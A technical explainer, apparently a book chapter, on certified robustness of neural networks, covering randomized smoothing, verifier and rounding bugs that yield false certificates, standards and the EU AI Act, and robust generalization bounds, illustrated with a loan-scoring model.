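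*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves this for σ = 1, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) states it for any σ. A change of size ‖δ‖ can therefore lower the transformed score of class A by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise a rival's by at most the same amount. The prediction holds while 2‖δ‖/σ is less than the gap between the two transformed scores, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R. Without the transform, the bound would have to use the maximum slope of p, 0.4/σ, everywhere, although p can be that steep only near p = 1/2. This would reduce the radius in the example from 0.32 to 0.25.

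Neither proof requires f to be continuous or to have a particular architecture. f only has to be measurable, so that the probability of each class under noise is well defined. Rounding income and debt to the nearest 0.01 made the CLEVER estimate infinite, but it barely affects the vote and can't invalidate the certificate. The base model can be arbitrarily large, provided someone can run it enough times. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues described smoothing as the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

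### From votes to a certificate

The theorem uses the true probabilities, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that an experiment must replace them with statistical confidence bounds. Cohen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most common class as A.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
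3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA, which exceeds the true pA with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new samples because the most common class in the first step may have led partly by chance. If the model classifies 90,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies as A, the lower bound on the probability of A is about 0.897 and the radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.316. With 900 out of 1,000 copies, the radius is only about 0.28.

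For simplicity, the procedure uses 1 − pA in place of pB, which covers the worst case, where all other votes go to a single rival. The guarantee still holds, but the certified radius can be much smaller than necessary. If pA is 0.6 and the strongest of many rivals has 0.1, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the simplified one gives 0.25σ.

Sampling limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The radius therefore can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25, even if the base model gives the same answer everywhere. This limit grows very slowly with n. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

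On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while predicting its class from 100 noisy copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

### What the certificate assumes

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the lender has to deploy that classifier instead of the base model. The two can disagree on the same applicant. The base model gives an applicant at (0.62, 0.40) a score of 0.02 and approves the loan, but it approves only about 47% of the applicant's noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.1 declines the loan.

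The deployed model must also draw random noise that an attacker can't predict. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) assumes the attacker knows the model and the clean input, but not the new noise drawn for each query. If the noise came from a fixed, known list, the attacker could search for an input change that makes the wrong class win the vote on that list.

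The theorem guarantees that the ideal vote's winner stays the same within the certified radius, but a finite vote can still abstain there. An attacker may find a change that leaves pA just above 1/2, where a small sample can't reliably identify the winner.

The user has to accept a failure probability, α, for each input. With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 inputs is at most 10. Lowering α to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius for 100,000 samples only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

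### More noise, less accuracy

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also hides more of the features that distinguish the classes. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had an ordinary accuracy of 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is half the full range. An ordinary network does badly on images this noisy, so the base model has to train on noisy images.

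A small σ certifies many inputs at small radii but none at large radii, while a large σ loses accuracy at small radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) found that the best σ varies widely from image to image. Simply choosing σ for each image would break the proof, because the theorem compares two votes that use the same σ, and a small change to the image could change σ and therefore the classifier.

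Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. Their method uses one smoothed model to choose σ from a short list, certifies that choice, and then uses a second smoothed model to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the failure probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than that of earlier methods with adaptive noise, by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1. Each prediction took about 60% more computation.

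### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing adds noise to the image, uses a second model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The certificate needs no new proof because the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as a single base model. A poor denoiser lowers accuracy but can't make the certificate unsound.

Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, are well suited to this task. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a publicly available diffusion model with an ImageNet classifier that was 88.6% accurate on its own, without training either further. A diffusion model trains on images of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, with a different value of a at each step. Smoothing uses x + σ·noise, so the method uses the step where σ² = (1 − a)/a and multiplies the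 noisy image by √a.

The method then removes all the noise in one pass. The usual process of many small steps produces sharper pictures, but classifiers were more accurate on the one-pass results. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the extra steps destroy information about the original image, because each one adds some new noise.

Even so, the denoiser makes mistakes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) shows that the denoiser's output equals the clean image plus σ times the error in its estimate of the noise, so the images that reach the classifier differ more from its training images as σ grows. To address this, the researchers search for noise that misleads the classifier after denoising and train the classifier on the resulting images.

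The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at four ℓ2 radii. Each method uses its best σ for each radius. DRT is an earlier method that trains several networks together.

| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 67 / 49 | 57 / 37 | 44 / 19 | 44 / 12 |
| DRT | 52.2 / 46.8 | 55.2 / 44.4 | 49.8 / 30.4 | 49.8 / 23.4 |
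| Diffusion denoiser, no further training (Carlini and colleagues) | 82.8 / 71.1 | 77.1 / 54.3 | 60.0 / 29.5 | 60.0 / 13.1 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on misleading noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79 / 74 | 79 / 64 | 68 / 40 | 68 / 29 |

The highest certified accuracies, in the last row, were measured on only 100 photographs, so each has a standard error of about four points or more. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 photographs. Without further training, the denoiser helps most at small radii and does worse than DRT at radius 3.

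Deterministic methods have much lower certified accuracy at the same radii. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 54.3% for Carlini and colleagues. At 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% with two billion parameters, while Zargarbashi and colleagues certify 56.1% by smoothing a ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25 million. But LipNeXt needs one run per image, and its guarantee has no failure probability. The smoothed ResNet-50 needs 2,000 runs, and the denoising methods in the table use about 10,000. Carlini and colleagues' classifier also benefited from extra training data.

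### Changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing gives much weaker guarantees against ℓ∞ changes when the number of input values, d, is large, because converting its ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius divides it by √d. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so √d is 388 and an ℓ2 radius of 1 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about two-thirds of one brightness level. Certifying the common ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even if all votes from 100,000 samples agreed, that would require a noise standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, which is larger than the full range of pixel values.

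A better analysis of the same votes can't solve this, because Cohen and colleagues prove that for every ℓ2 change larger than R, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed prediction changes. They also point out that larger images tolerate more noise. For example, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels divides the noise by four, so an image with four times the width and height could use four times the σ. But √d would also grow fourfold, so the ℓ∞ radius would only stay constant.

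On small images, the loss from converting an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ guarantee can be acceptable. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 radius of 0.44. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier pretrained on many other images and certified 65.5% accuracy at the larger ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 91.2%. The best interval-trained network certifies a similar 66.0% at 2/255, but its ordinary accuracy is 83.5%. At 8/255, however, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy has already fallen to 35.5% at radius 1, below the 40.4% that SortNet certifies at 8/255.

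Other kinds of noise suit other perturbation sets. Laplace noise gives certificates for ℓ1 changes, and random deletion works for text. CERT-ED, a 2024 method that Zargarbashi and colleagues use, deletes each token (a word or part of a word) with probability q before classifying. If an attacker replaces r tokens, deletion removes all of them with probability qʳ, and the classifier then receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The vote share can therefore fall by at most 1 − qʳ. With q = 0.9 and a share of 0.95, five replacements leave at least 0.54, so the label can't change.

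### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a way to avoid most of the sampling. Their *proxy certificate* certifies a prediction if the model's score for the predicted class on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold λ. The standard version still uses 50 noisy copies to choose the class, so it needs 51 runs instead of 2,000.

Calibration sets only λ and requires a few hundred unlabeled clean inputs from the same source as future clean inputs. The method runs the full smoothing certificate once on each input. It then adds noise to the inputs that failed certification and counts how many the proxy would approve at a given λ. It chooses the lowest λ for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) stays below a target, where k is this count and n is the number of calibration inputs.

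The target rate of false approvals must be lower than the rate the user accepts, because an attack can raise it. Suppose the user accepts false approvals for 5% of inputs, with σ = 0.5 and an attack radius of 0.25. By the smoothing theorem, an attack of this size can raise an approval rate of 1.6% to at most 5%, since Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.016) + 0.25/0.5) is about 0.05. The target is therefore 1.6%, which allows up to seven false approvals among 500 calibration inputs. At radius 0.5 the target falls to 0.41%, and the method can't approve anything with fewer than 244 calibration inputs.

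On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of the ResNet-50's predictions, while full smoothing certified 70.1%. Predictions that were both correct and approved made up 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. The gap widens with the radius. At 0.5 the figures are 28.0% and 47.6%, and at 0.75 the proxy approves nothing. The system can also run full smoothing whenever the proxy rejects an input. At radius 0.14, this takes 829 runs per image on average and approves 72.4% of predictions, 2.3 points more than full smoothing alone, because the proxy approves some images that full smoothing would not certify.

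The guarantee is *marginal*, meaning that the probability that an attack changes a prediction and the proxy still approves it is at most 5% on average over random calibration sets, future clean inputs and noise. The proxy could therefore approve a particular vulnerable input almost every time and still meet its guarantee, if such inputs are rare enough. The full certificate instead limits the probability of a false certificate to 0.1% for each input separately.

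The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so the error rate among approved inputs can be higher. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the proxy approved some images that lacked a full certificate. These made up 2.8% of all images, 6% of approved images and 12% of approved cat images. The average also fails to hold if the clean inputs change over time or an attacker can choose which of them to submit. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore recommend the proxy for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

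## Checking that a certificate holds for the deployed model

A certificate is a statement about a mathematical function, but a lender deploys a program that runs on particular hardware. A certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct, either because the program computed the bound incorrectly or because the deployed model isn't the function in the proof.

A small numerical error can make a certificate wrong. The loan model's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 4, so the applicant at (0.8, 0.3), who scores 0.5, has a certified radius of 0.5/4 = 0.125. A program that underestimates the constant as 3.6 reports a radius of 0.139. If income falls by 0.13 and debt rises by 0.13, the change is within that reported radius, but the score drops to −0.02 and the lender declines the loan.

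### Approaching the constant from below or above

Underestimates are a particular risk in ℓ2, because programs usually approximate spectral norms iteratively. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a starting vector v by MᵀM, which turns it towards the direction that the matrix M stretches most, and then returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. This ratio can't exceed the norm, so stopping early gives too small a value. If the starting vector is at right angles to the direction of greatest stretch, the method may never converge to that direction.

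Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of a matrix M from above. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm, so after n replacements its 2ⁿ-th root is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. The bound improves at each step because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others.

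Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 4 and the perpendicular direction by 3, the margin is 0.5, and nothing else in the network amplifies changes. If power iteration starts halfway between the two directions, the methods give these results:

| Steps | L from power iteration | Radius | L from Gram iteration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.536 | 0.1414 | 5.000 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 3.784 | 0.1321 | 4.285 | 0.1167 |
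| 2 | 3.920 | 0.1276 | 4.048 | 0.1235 |
| 3 | 3.973 | 0.1258 | 4.002 | 0.1249 |

The valid radius is 0.125. Power iteration always gives a radius that is too large, but Gram iteration gives a valid one no matter which step it stops at.

Rounding can produce a false certificate even when the method approaches from above, so a sound program rounds outward, which means rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Suppose a lower bound on the margin is 0.206 + 0.206 − 0.413 = −0.001, and the program keeps two decimals. Rounding each term to the nearest hundredth gives 0.21 + 0.21 − 0.41 = 0.01, so the program issues a false certificate. Rounding outward gives 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.02, and the program issues none.

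### Errors in the certifier's code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three ways to obtain false certificates from the code that Leino and colleagues published for their abstaining networks.

One bug was in power iteration. The code rescaled the vector to length 1 after each step and, to avoid dividing by zero, divided by the length plus 10⁻⁹. When a layer's weights are small, the length can be far below 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector is much too short. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, and therefore a norm of 10⁻⁵, the code reported 9.43 × 10⁻⁶. Running more steps would not have fixed the error.

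To exploit the bug, Tobler and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten MNIST digits with 98.45% accuracy and no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the model's real sensitivity essentially unchanged. The code then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Using attacks, they found counterexamples within that radius for 8,682 of the test inputs the code had certified. They had altered the weights on purpose, so the result doesn't show that certificates for normally trained models were wrong. But anyone who publishes a model could do the same to make it look robust.

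The second error was in how the code handled ties. When looking for the runner-up class, it excluded every class whose score equalled the top score, instead of only the predicted class. If all scores were equal, no class remained to compare against, and the code certified the input at any radius even though it lay on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and the researchers found them for models trained on three image datasets. The third error came from rounding. When the weights were about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every input.

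Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. The checker has to prove that the model's output is robust whenever the program returns "certified". The program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, shortens the fractions to 16 decimals, and adds a bound on the resulting error. On an MNIST model with robust training, it certified 95.74% of test inputs at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the older code.

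Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for this model and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 model. The certifier works only on fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that layers add to their outputs), and its proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices without proving them.

*ConstraintFlow* (2024) offers a language for describing certifiers that bound a network's outputs, and an automatic procedure that can prove these certifiers sound for arbitrary network architectures within minutes.

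### Rounding in the deployed model

The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Deployed networks often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that the verified certifier issued false certificates for this reason. On the three image models from the earlier work, these occurred at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates, because the rounding errors were tiny and most certificates had more than enough slack to absorb them.

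However, the certifier never checks that the rounding errors are tiny, and a model's supplier can make them large. Suppose the supplier changes the loan model so that it adds 1,000,000 to the first hidden value and subtracts it again before using the value. In real arithmetic, this changes neither the model's output nor L. But 32-bit numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so for an applicant at (0.5, 0.29), the hidden value of 0.21 becomes 0.1875. The score falls from 0.02 to −0.025, and the lender declines a loan that it would have approved under the real arithmetic assumed in the proof.

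Murray made a similar change to the MNIST model by adding 1,000,000 to every value in its last hidden layer and compensating in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, the search found another image within the radius that the 32-bit model classified differently, so at least those 24 certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and at least 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified images).

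A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's method keeps the constant L for the real-number score gap and bounds the rounding error separately. If E₁ bounds the error in the margin at the certified input and E₂ bounds it everywhere in the perturbation set, the certificate requires

computed margin − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

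Both errors count because the computed margin may be too high at the original input and too low at the changed one. For the loan applicant at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.12, the first two terms leave 0.02, so the two error bounds must add up to less than 0.02. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

Accounting for rounding reduced the share of certified inputs from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs were about 200 times as large as the radius. A network of the same design for handwritten characters, whose inputs were 35 times as large as the radius, lost just over one percentage point. Running the CIFAR-10 model in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, and measuring how far the 32-bit results differed, raised its certified share to 32.95%.

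The method certified nothing on any of the models in 16-bit arithmetic. Many large models run in 16 bits or fewer, so this is a serious gap. Murray's theory has a computer-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not. The theory also does not cover some specialised hardware operations.

### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Many verification tools have no proof that their own code is correct, so users depend on tests, but usually nobody knows the right answer to a test in advance. If no tool in a competition finds a counterexample, the organisers treat the network as robust, so a false proof can go unnoticed.

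*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds test problems whose answers follow from their construction. In one kind, two hidden units receive the same value s but add constants b and c, with b > c. The difference max(0, s + b) − max(0, s + c) is then never negative, so adding a positive constant guarantees a positive margin whatever the earlier layers compute. A verifier that bounds the two units separately can still get a negative lower bound on this margin.

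In a test of five leading tools on 225 robust instances, several reported counterexamples that don't exist, mostly because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for example, when the radius was 99.9% of the exact distance to the decision boundary.

A separate test used radii larger than the exact distance, so the networks were not robust. One popular tool made the more dangerous error of declaring some of them robust, because of a bug in how it handled output conditions joined by "or". Such conditions are common because a counterexample is an input that the network assigns to the second class, or the third, and so on. The developers have since fixed the bug.

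The known answers are less certain for 22 of the 225 instances, which use polynomials instead of ReLUs. Their labels depend on a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which found no decision boundary within the radius but doesn't prove that there isn't one.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so a correct proof and an accepted counterexample could contradict each other. For the loan applicant, every change within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1249 leaves the loan approved, but a tolerance of 0.0002 would admit a change of 0.1251, which flips the decision.

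Ladner and colleagues explain that under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the original specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment and compare the output with the specification. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't count against a tool that reported a proof. This run uses floating-point arithmetic, so the verdict on a borderline input may still depend on the software.

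### Changes between certification and use

A sound verifier can still certify the wrong model, for example when its user overlooks preprocessing. Suppose the lender rounds income and debt to the nearest 0.01 before scoring. Rounding moves each value by up to 0.005, so the difference between two applicants' values can grow by up to 0.01. A certified radius of 0.125 around the rounded values therefore guarantees a radius of only 0.115 around the original ones. Resizing or compressing an image before classification needs the same kind of analysis.

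*Quantisation* stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. This changes the function the model computes. If a device stores only multiples of 0.25, the loan model's constant of 0.4 becomes 0.5. The applicant's score drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and the true radius from 0.125 to 0.1, so the original certificate is false. The lender can either certify the quantised model directly or bound how much the two models' scores can differ and subtract that bound from the margin. Here the difference is 0.1, which gives the correct radius of (0.5 − 0.1)/4 = 0.1. Murray notes that methods for bounding this difference have assumed real-number arithmetic for both models.

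Retraining changes the function a model computes, so old certificates no longer apply, even if test accuracy stays the same. A certificate should therefore identify the exact weights, number format and preprocessing code it covers, for instance with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change.

### Checking a certificate without seeing the model

An auditor or customer often can't inspect the weights because the owner keeps them secret. Zero-knowledge proofs address this problem. In *Certified but Private*, the owner first publishes a *commitment*, a piece of data that hides the weights but can't later be matched to different ones. Both sides agree on the input, the radius and the network's architecture.

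The owner then computes bounds with CROWN, the linear relaxation method, and proves that they are valid for the committed weights. The proof can skip much of the computation used to find the bounds. For example, the owner can search privately for lines that enclose each activation function and prove only that the chosen lines enclose it. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, producing the proof took 5 minutes and checking it took 10 seconds.

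These systems calculate with integers, so the owner has to multiply each number by a scaling factor and round it. If the owner doesn't round outward, the bound can be wrong, as in the two-decimal example, and the cryptography then proves only that the owner carried out an unsound calculation correctly. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, September 2026) identifies this gap in earlier protocols and notes that their arithmetic loses more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic. It uses interval bounds designed to stay sound under integer arithmetic, for both fully connected and convolutional networks. *Certified but Private* offers only experiments as evidence that its rounding is sound.

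A valid proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the one in use. The owner could certify one model and serve customers another, unless each answer comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

### What standards and the law require

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. It sets no minimum radius or certified accuracy, so a supplier's statement that it followed the standard doesn't show how robust the model is.

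Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must, where appropriate, take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. The article doesn't require a formal proof or set a numerical threshold. A certificate can help a provider show compliance, but it covers only one kind of failure.

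The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the lender's model would fall under Article 15. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

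### A checklist for robustness claims

A reader who meets a claim such as "80% certified robust accuracy at radius 0.3" can ask:

- Which norm and input scale does the radius use, and does it apply before or after preprocessing?
- Does the 80% count inputs with proofs, or inputs for which an attack failed? Do timeouts count as errors?
- If the proof uses a Lipschitz constant, can the method that computed it only overestimate it?
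- Does the proof cover rounding in both the verifier and the deployed model, at the precision the model actually uses?
- Has anyone proved the verifier's code correct, or tested it on networks known to be non-robust as well as on robust ones?
- Can an independent attack find a counterexample within the certified radius? A single valid one refutes that input's certificate.
- If the certificate comes from randomized smoothing, does the deployed system really take the noisy vote, and what failure probability does the claim allow?
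- Do the weights, number format, software and preprocessing match the certified version, and who repeats the check after an update?

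## From certified test inputs to a bound on error in use

A certificate covers one input, but the lender wants to know how often the model will fail on future applicants. Robust error is the probability of such a failure across that whole population. A test set can only estimate this probability, so any bound has to allow for the chance that the model did unusually well on the sample.

### Fresh test inputs

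Suppose the lender tests 1,000 applicants, and the model is both correct and certified at the required radius for 700 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values between 0 and 1, limits how lucky this sample can be. With n inputs, the observed share exceeds the true share by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% and solving for t gives

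t = √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)) = √(3.00/2,000) = 0.039.

With 95% confidence, robust accuracy is therefore at least 66.1% and robust error at most 33.9%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution raises the lower bound on robust accuracy to about 67.5%. The allowance for luck shrinks slowly, from 12 percentage points with 100 inputs to 1.2 with 10,000. For Hoeffding's inequality to give the 10% upper bound on robust error that the lender requires, 939 of the 1,000 applicants would have to pass.

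Successful attacks help give a lower bound on robust error. In the earlier example with 700 certified applicants, the model misjudged 80 others and attacks flipped the decision for 120 more, so robust error on the sample was at least 20%. With the 5% failure probability split between the two bounds, robust error in the population is between 15.7% and 34.3%. More than half of this range comes from the remaining 100 applicants, who had neither a certificate nor a successful attack. A larger test set won't narrow that part, but a better verifier or attack might.

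The calculation assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from the population in which the model will be used. This is hard for a lender to arrange because it learns whether people repay only if it approves their loans. A test set of past borrowers therefore leaves out everyone it declined. Applications from the same household also aren't independent of each other.

The lender also has to fix the model and the radius before seeing any results on these inputs. If it tests 20 models and keeps the best, any of the 20 could have scored well by luck. Replacing ln(1/0.05) with ln(20/0.05) makes the bound hold for all 20 at once but lowers the guaranteed robust accuracy from 66.1% to 64.5%.

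This rule does not apply to the choice of verifier. The lender can try several sound tools on the same test set and count every input that any of them certifies. With randomized smoothing, the lender also has to subtract the certificates' failure probability, usually 0.1%.

### Bounds from the training data

A lender with few labelled applicants may want to train on all of them and derive the bound from the training results. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly, because training selected the model for its performance on those inputs. Accuracy can be much lower on new inputs. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 96% accuracy under attack on its training images and 47% on test images.

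The remedy is the same as for the 20 models, except that the bound now has to hold for every model that training could have produced. Since there are infinitely many, it uses a measure of complexity instead of a count. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. One assigns each training example a random sign, +1 or −1, finds the model whose losses correlate best with the signs, and averages this correlation over all choices of signs. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − α, every model in the class satisfies

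true worst-case loss ≤ training worst-case loss + 2·complexity + 3·√(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

Both worst-case losses are averages over inputs. The training value has to be exact or an upper bound, so the loss that an attack finds isn't enough.

This formula uses the complexity of the worst-case losses, which can be higher than that of the ordinary losses. For example, if a linear model scores an input x by w·x, an ℓ∞ change of size ε can reduce the true class's score by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss also depends on the sum of the absolute weights. Even if training limits the ℓ2 length of w to W, this sum can reach W√d when the weights are spread evenly over d input values. Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity rises by at most εW√(d/n) and is always at least a fixed fraction of that amount. ImageNet photographs have 192 times as many values as MNIST digits, so keeping this term constant requires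 192 times as many training examples. Limiting ‖w‖₁ itself removes the dependence on d.

The dependence on the number of inputs, d, comes from a mismatch between the norm of the changes and the norm of the weights. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to all ℓp changes. In the restatement by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (*Bridging the Gap*, 2024), the extra term contains the larger of d^(1 − 1/p − 1/r) and 1 if training limits the ℓr norm of the weights. For ℓ2 changes and an ℓ2 limit, the exponent is 0, so the number of inputs no longer matters.

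For neural networks, the known upper bounds are too large to use. *S2O* (2026) restates one for ReLU networks with k layers of h units. Apart from a constant and a smaller term, the allowance added to the training loss is

(B + ε)·k·√(h·ln(kh)·Φ) / (γ√n),

where B limits the length of the inputs and γ is the margin that counts as correct in training. Φ multiplies the squared spectral norms of all layers and then multiplies the result by the sum of ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂² over the layers. Even if all layers are orthogonal, which makes every spectral norm 1, Φ is still kh. With ten layers of 1,000 units, B + ε = 1 and a million training examples, the allowance is about 96/γ. Such a network can't have margins above about 1.4 on inputs from two different classes, so the allowance is at least 68. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound provides no information.

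*Does Order Matter* (2026) proves, for regression with squared error, that some of the gap between training and test results is unavoidable if a model fits noise in its training data. If the labels contain noise with variance σ², no model can have a true error below σ². But the worst-case training error of a model with Lipschitz constant L is at most (√E + Lε)², where E is its ordinary training error. With σ² = 0.09, E = 0.01 and Lε = 0.1, the worst-case training error is at most 0.04, so the gap is at least 0.05.

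### Why a vote can learn what a single model can't

Learning may still succeed when complexity is high, since the bound may be loose. But Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that robust training itself can fail. Their result concerns the *VC dimension* of a class of models, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning. With enough examples, the model with the fewest training errors does almost as well as the best in the class.

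In lending terms, their construction starts with m creditworthy applicants whose perturbation sets don't overlap. For every subset of these applicants, the class contains one rule, which rejects a single point near each applicant in the subset and approves everything else. No two rules reject the same point. The VC dimension of the class is at most 1, because its rules can't give any two points all four combinations of answers. But each rule fails to be robust on exactly the applicants in its subset, so the class of worst-case losses has a VC dimension of at least m.

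If the training data include only some of these applicants, many rules look perfect on them but fail near the others. Montasser and colleagues use this to show that every *proper* learner, one that must output a rule from the class, can fail. For any number of training examples, there is a class of this kind on which a proper learner has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfectly robust rule.

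An *improper* learner may combine rules. In the lending example, a majority vote among any three rules approves everyone, because at most one is wrong at any point. The 2019 paper proves that a suitable vote works for every class with a finite VC dimension v and every perturbation set, but the number of examples in its guarantee could grow exponentially with v.

Two papers removed the exponential growth. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains robust models on random resamples of the data and takes their majority vote. If the class contains a perfectly robust model, the vote's robust error is at most a constant times (v + ln(1/α))/n. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently obtained the same rate, as well as the best possible rate when no model in the class is perfectly robust.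 Both rates match those of ordinary learning up to a constant factor, so in the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples.

In the second method, each model trains on a random subset that includes each example with probability 1/2. A model is right throughout the perturbation set of every example in its subset, so it can err there only if its subset left the example out. If such errors occurred on too many examples, the models would have to produce more patterns of errors than a class with VC dimension v allows. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that if one removes each example in turn and retrains, the models' vote fails on at most 60v of the removed examples. Straight-line rules on income and debt have v = 3, so with 10,000 examples the expected robust error is at most 180/10,000, or 1.8%, provided some line is perfectly robust.

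This doesn't carry over easily to neural networks. Their VC dimension usually grows with the number of parameters, and for v = 1,000,000, 60v is 60 million examples. Each training run also has to find the model with the lowest worst-case training error, which adversarial training only approximates. The vote may also need many runs. Montasser proves that for some classes no method can succeed with fewer than 2^(v+1) − 1 runs, however many examples it has, whereas three are enough in ordinary learning.

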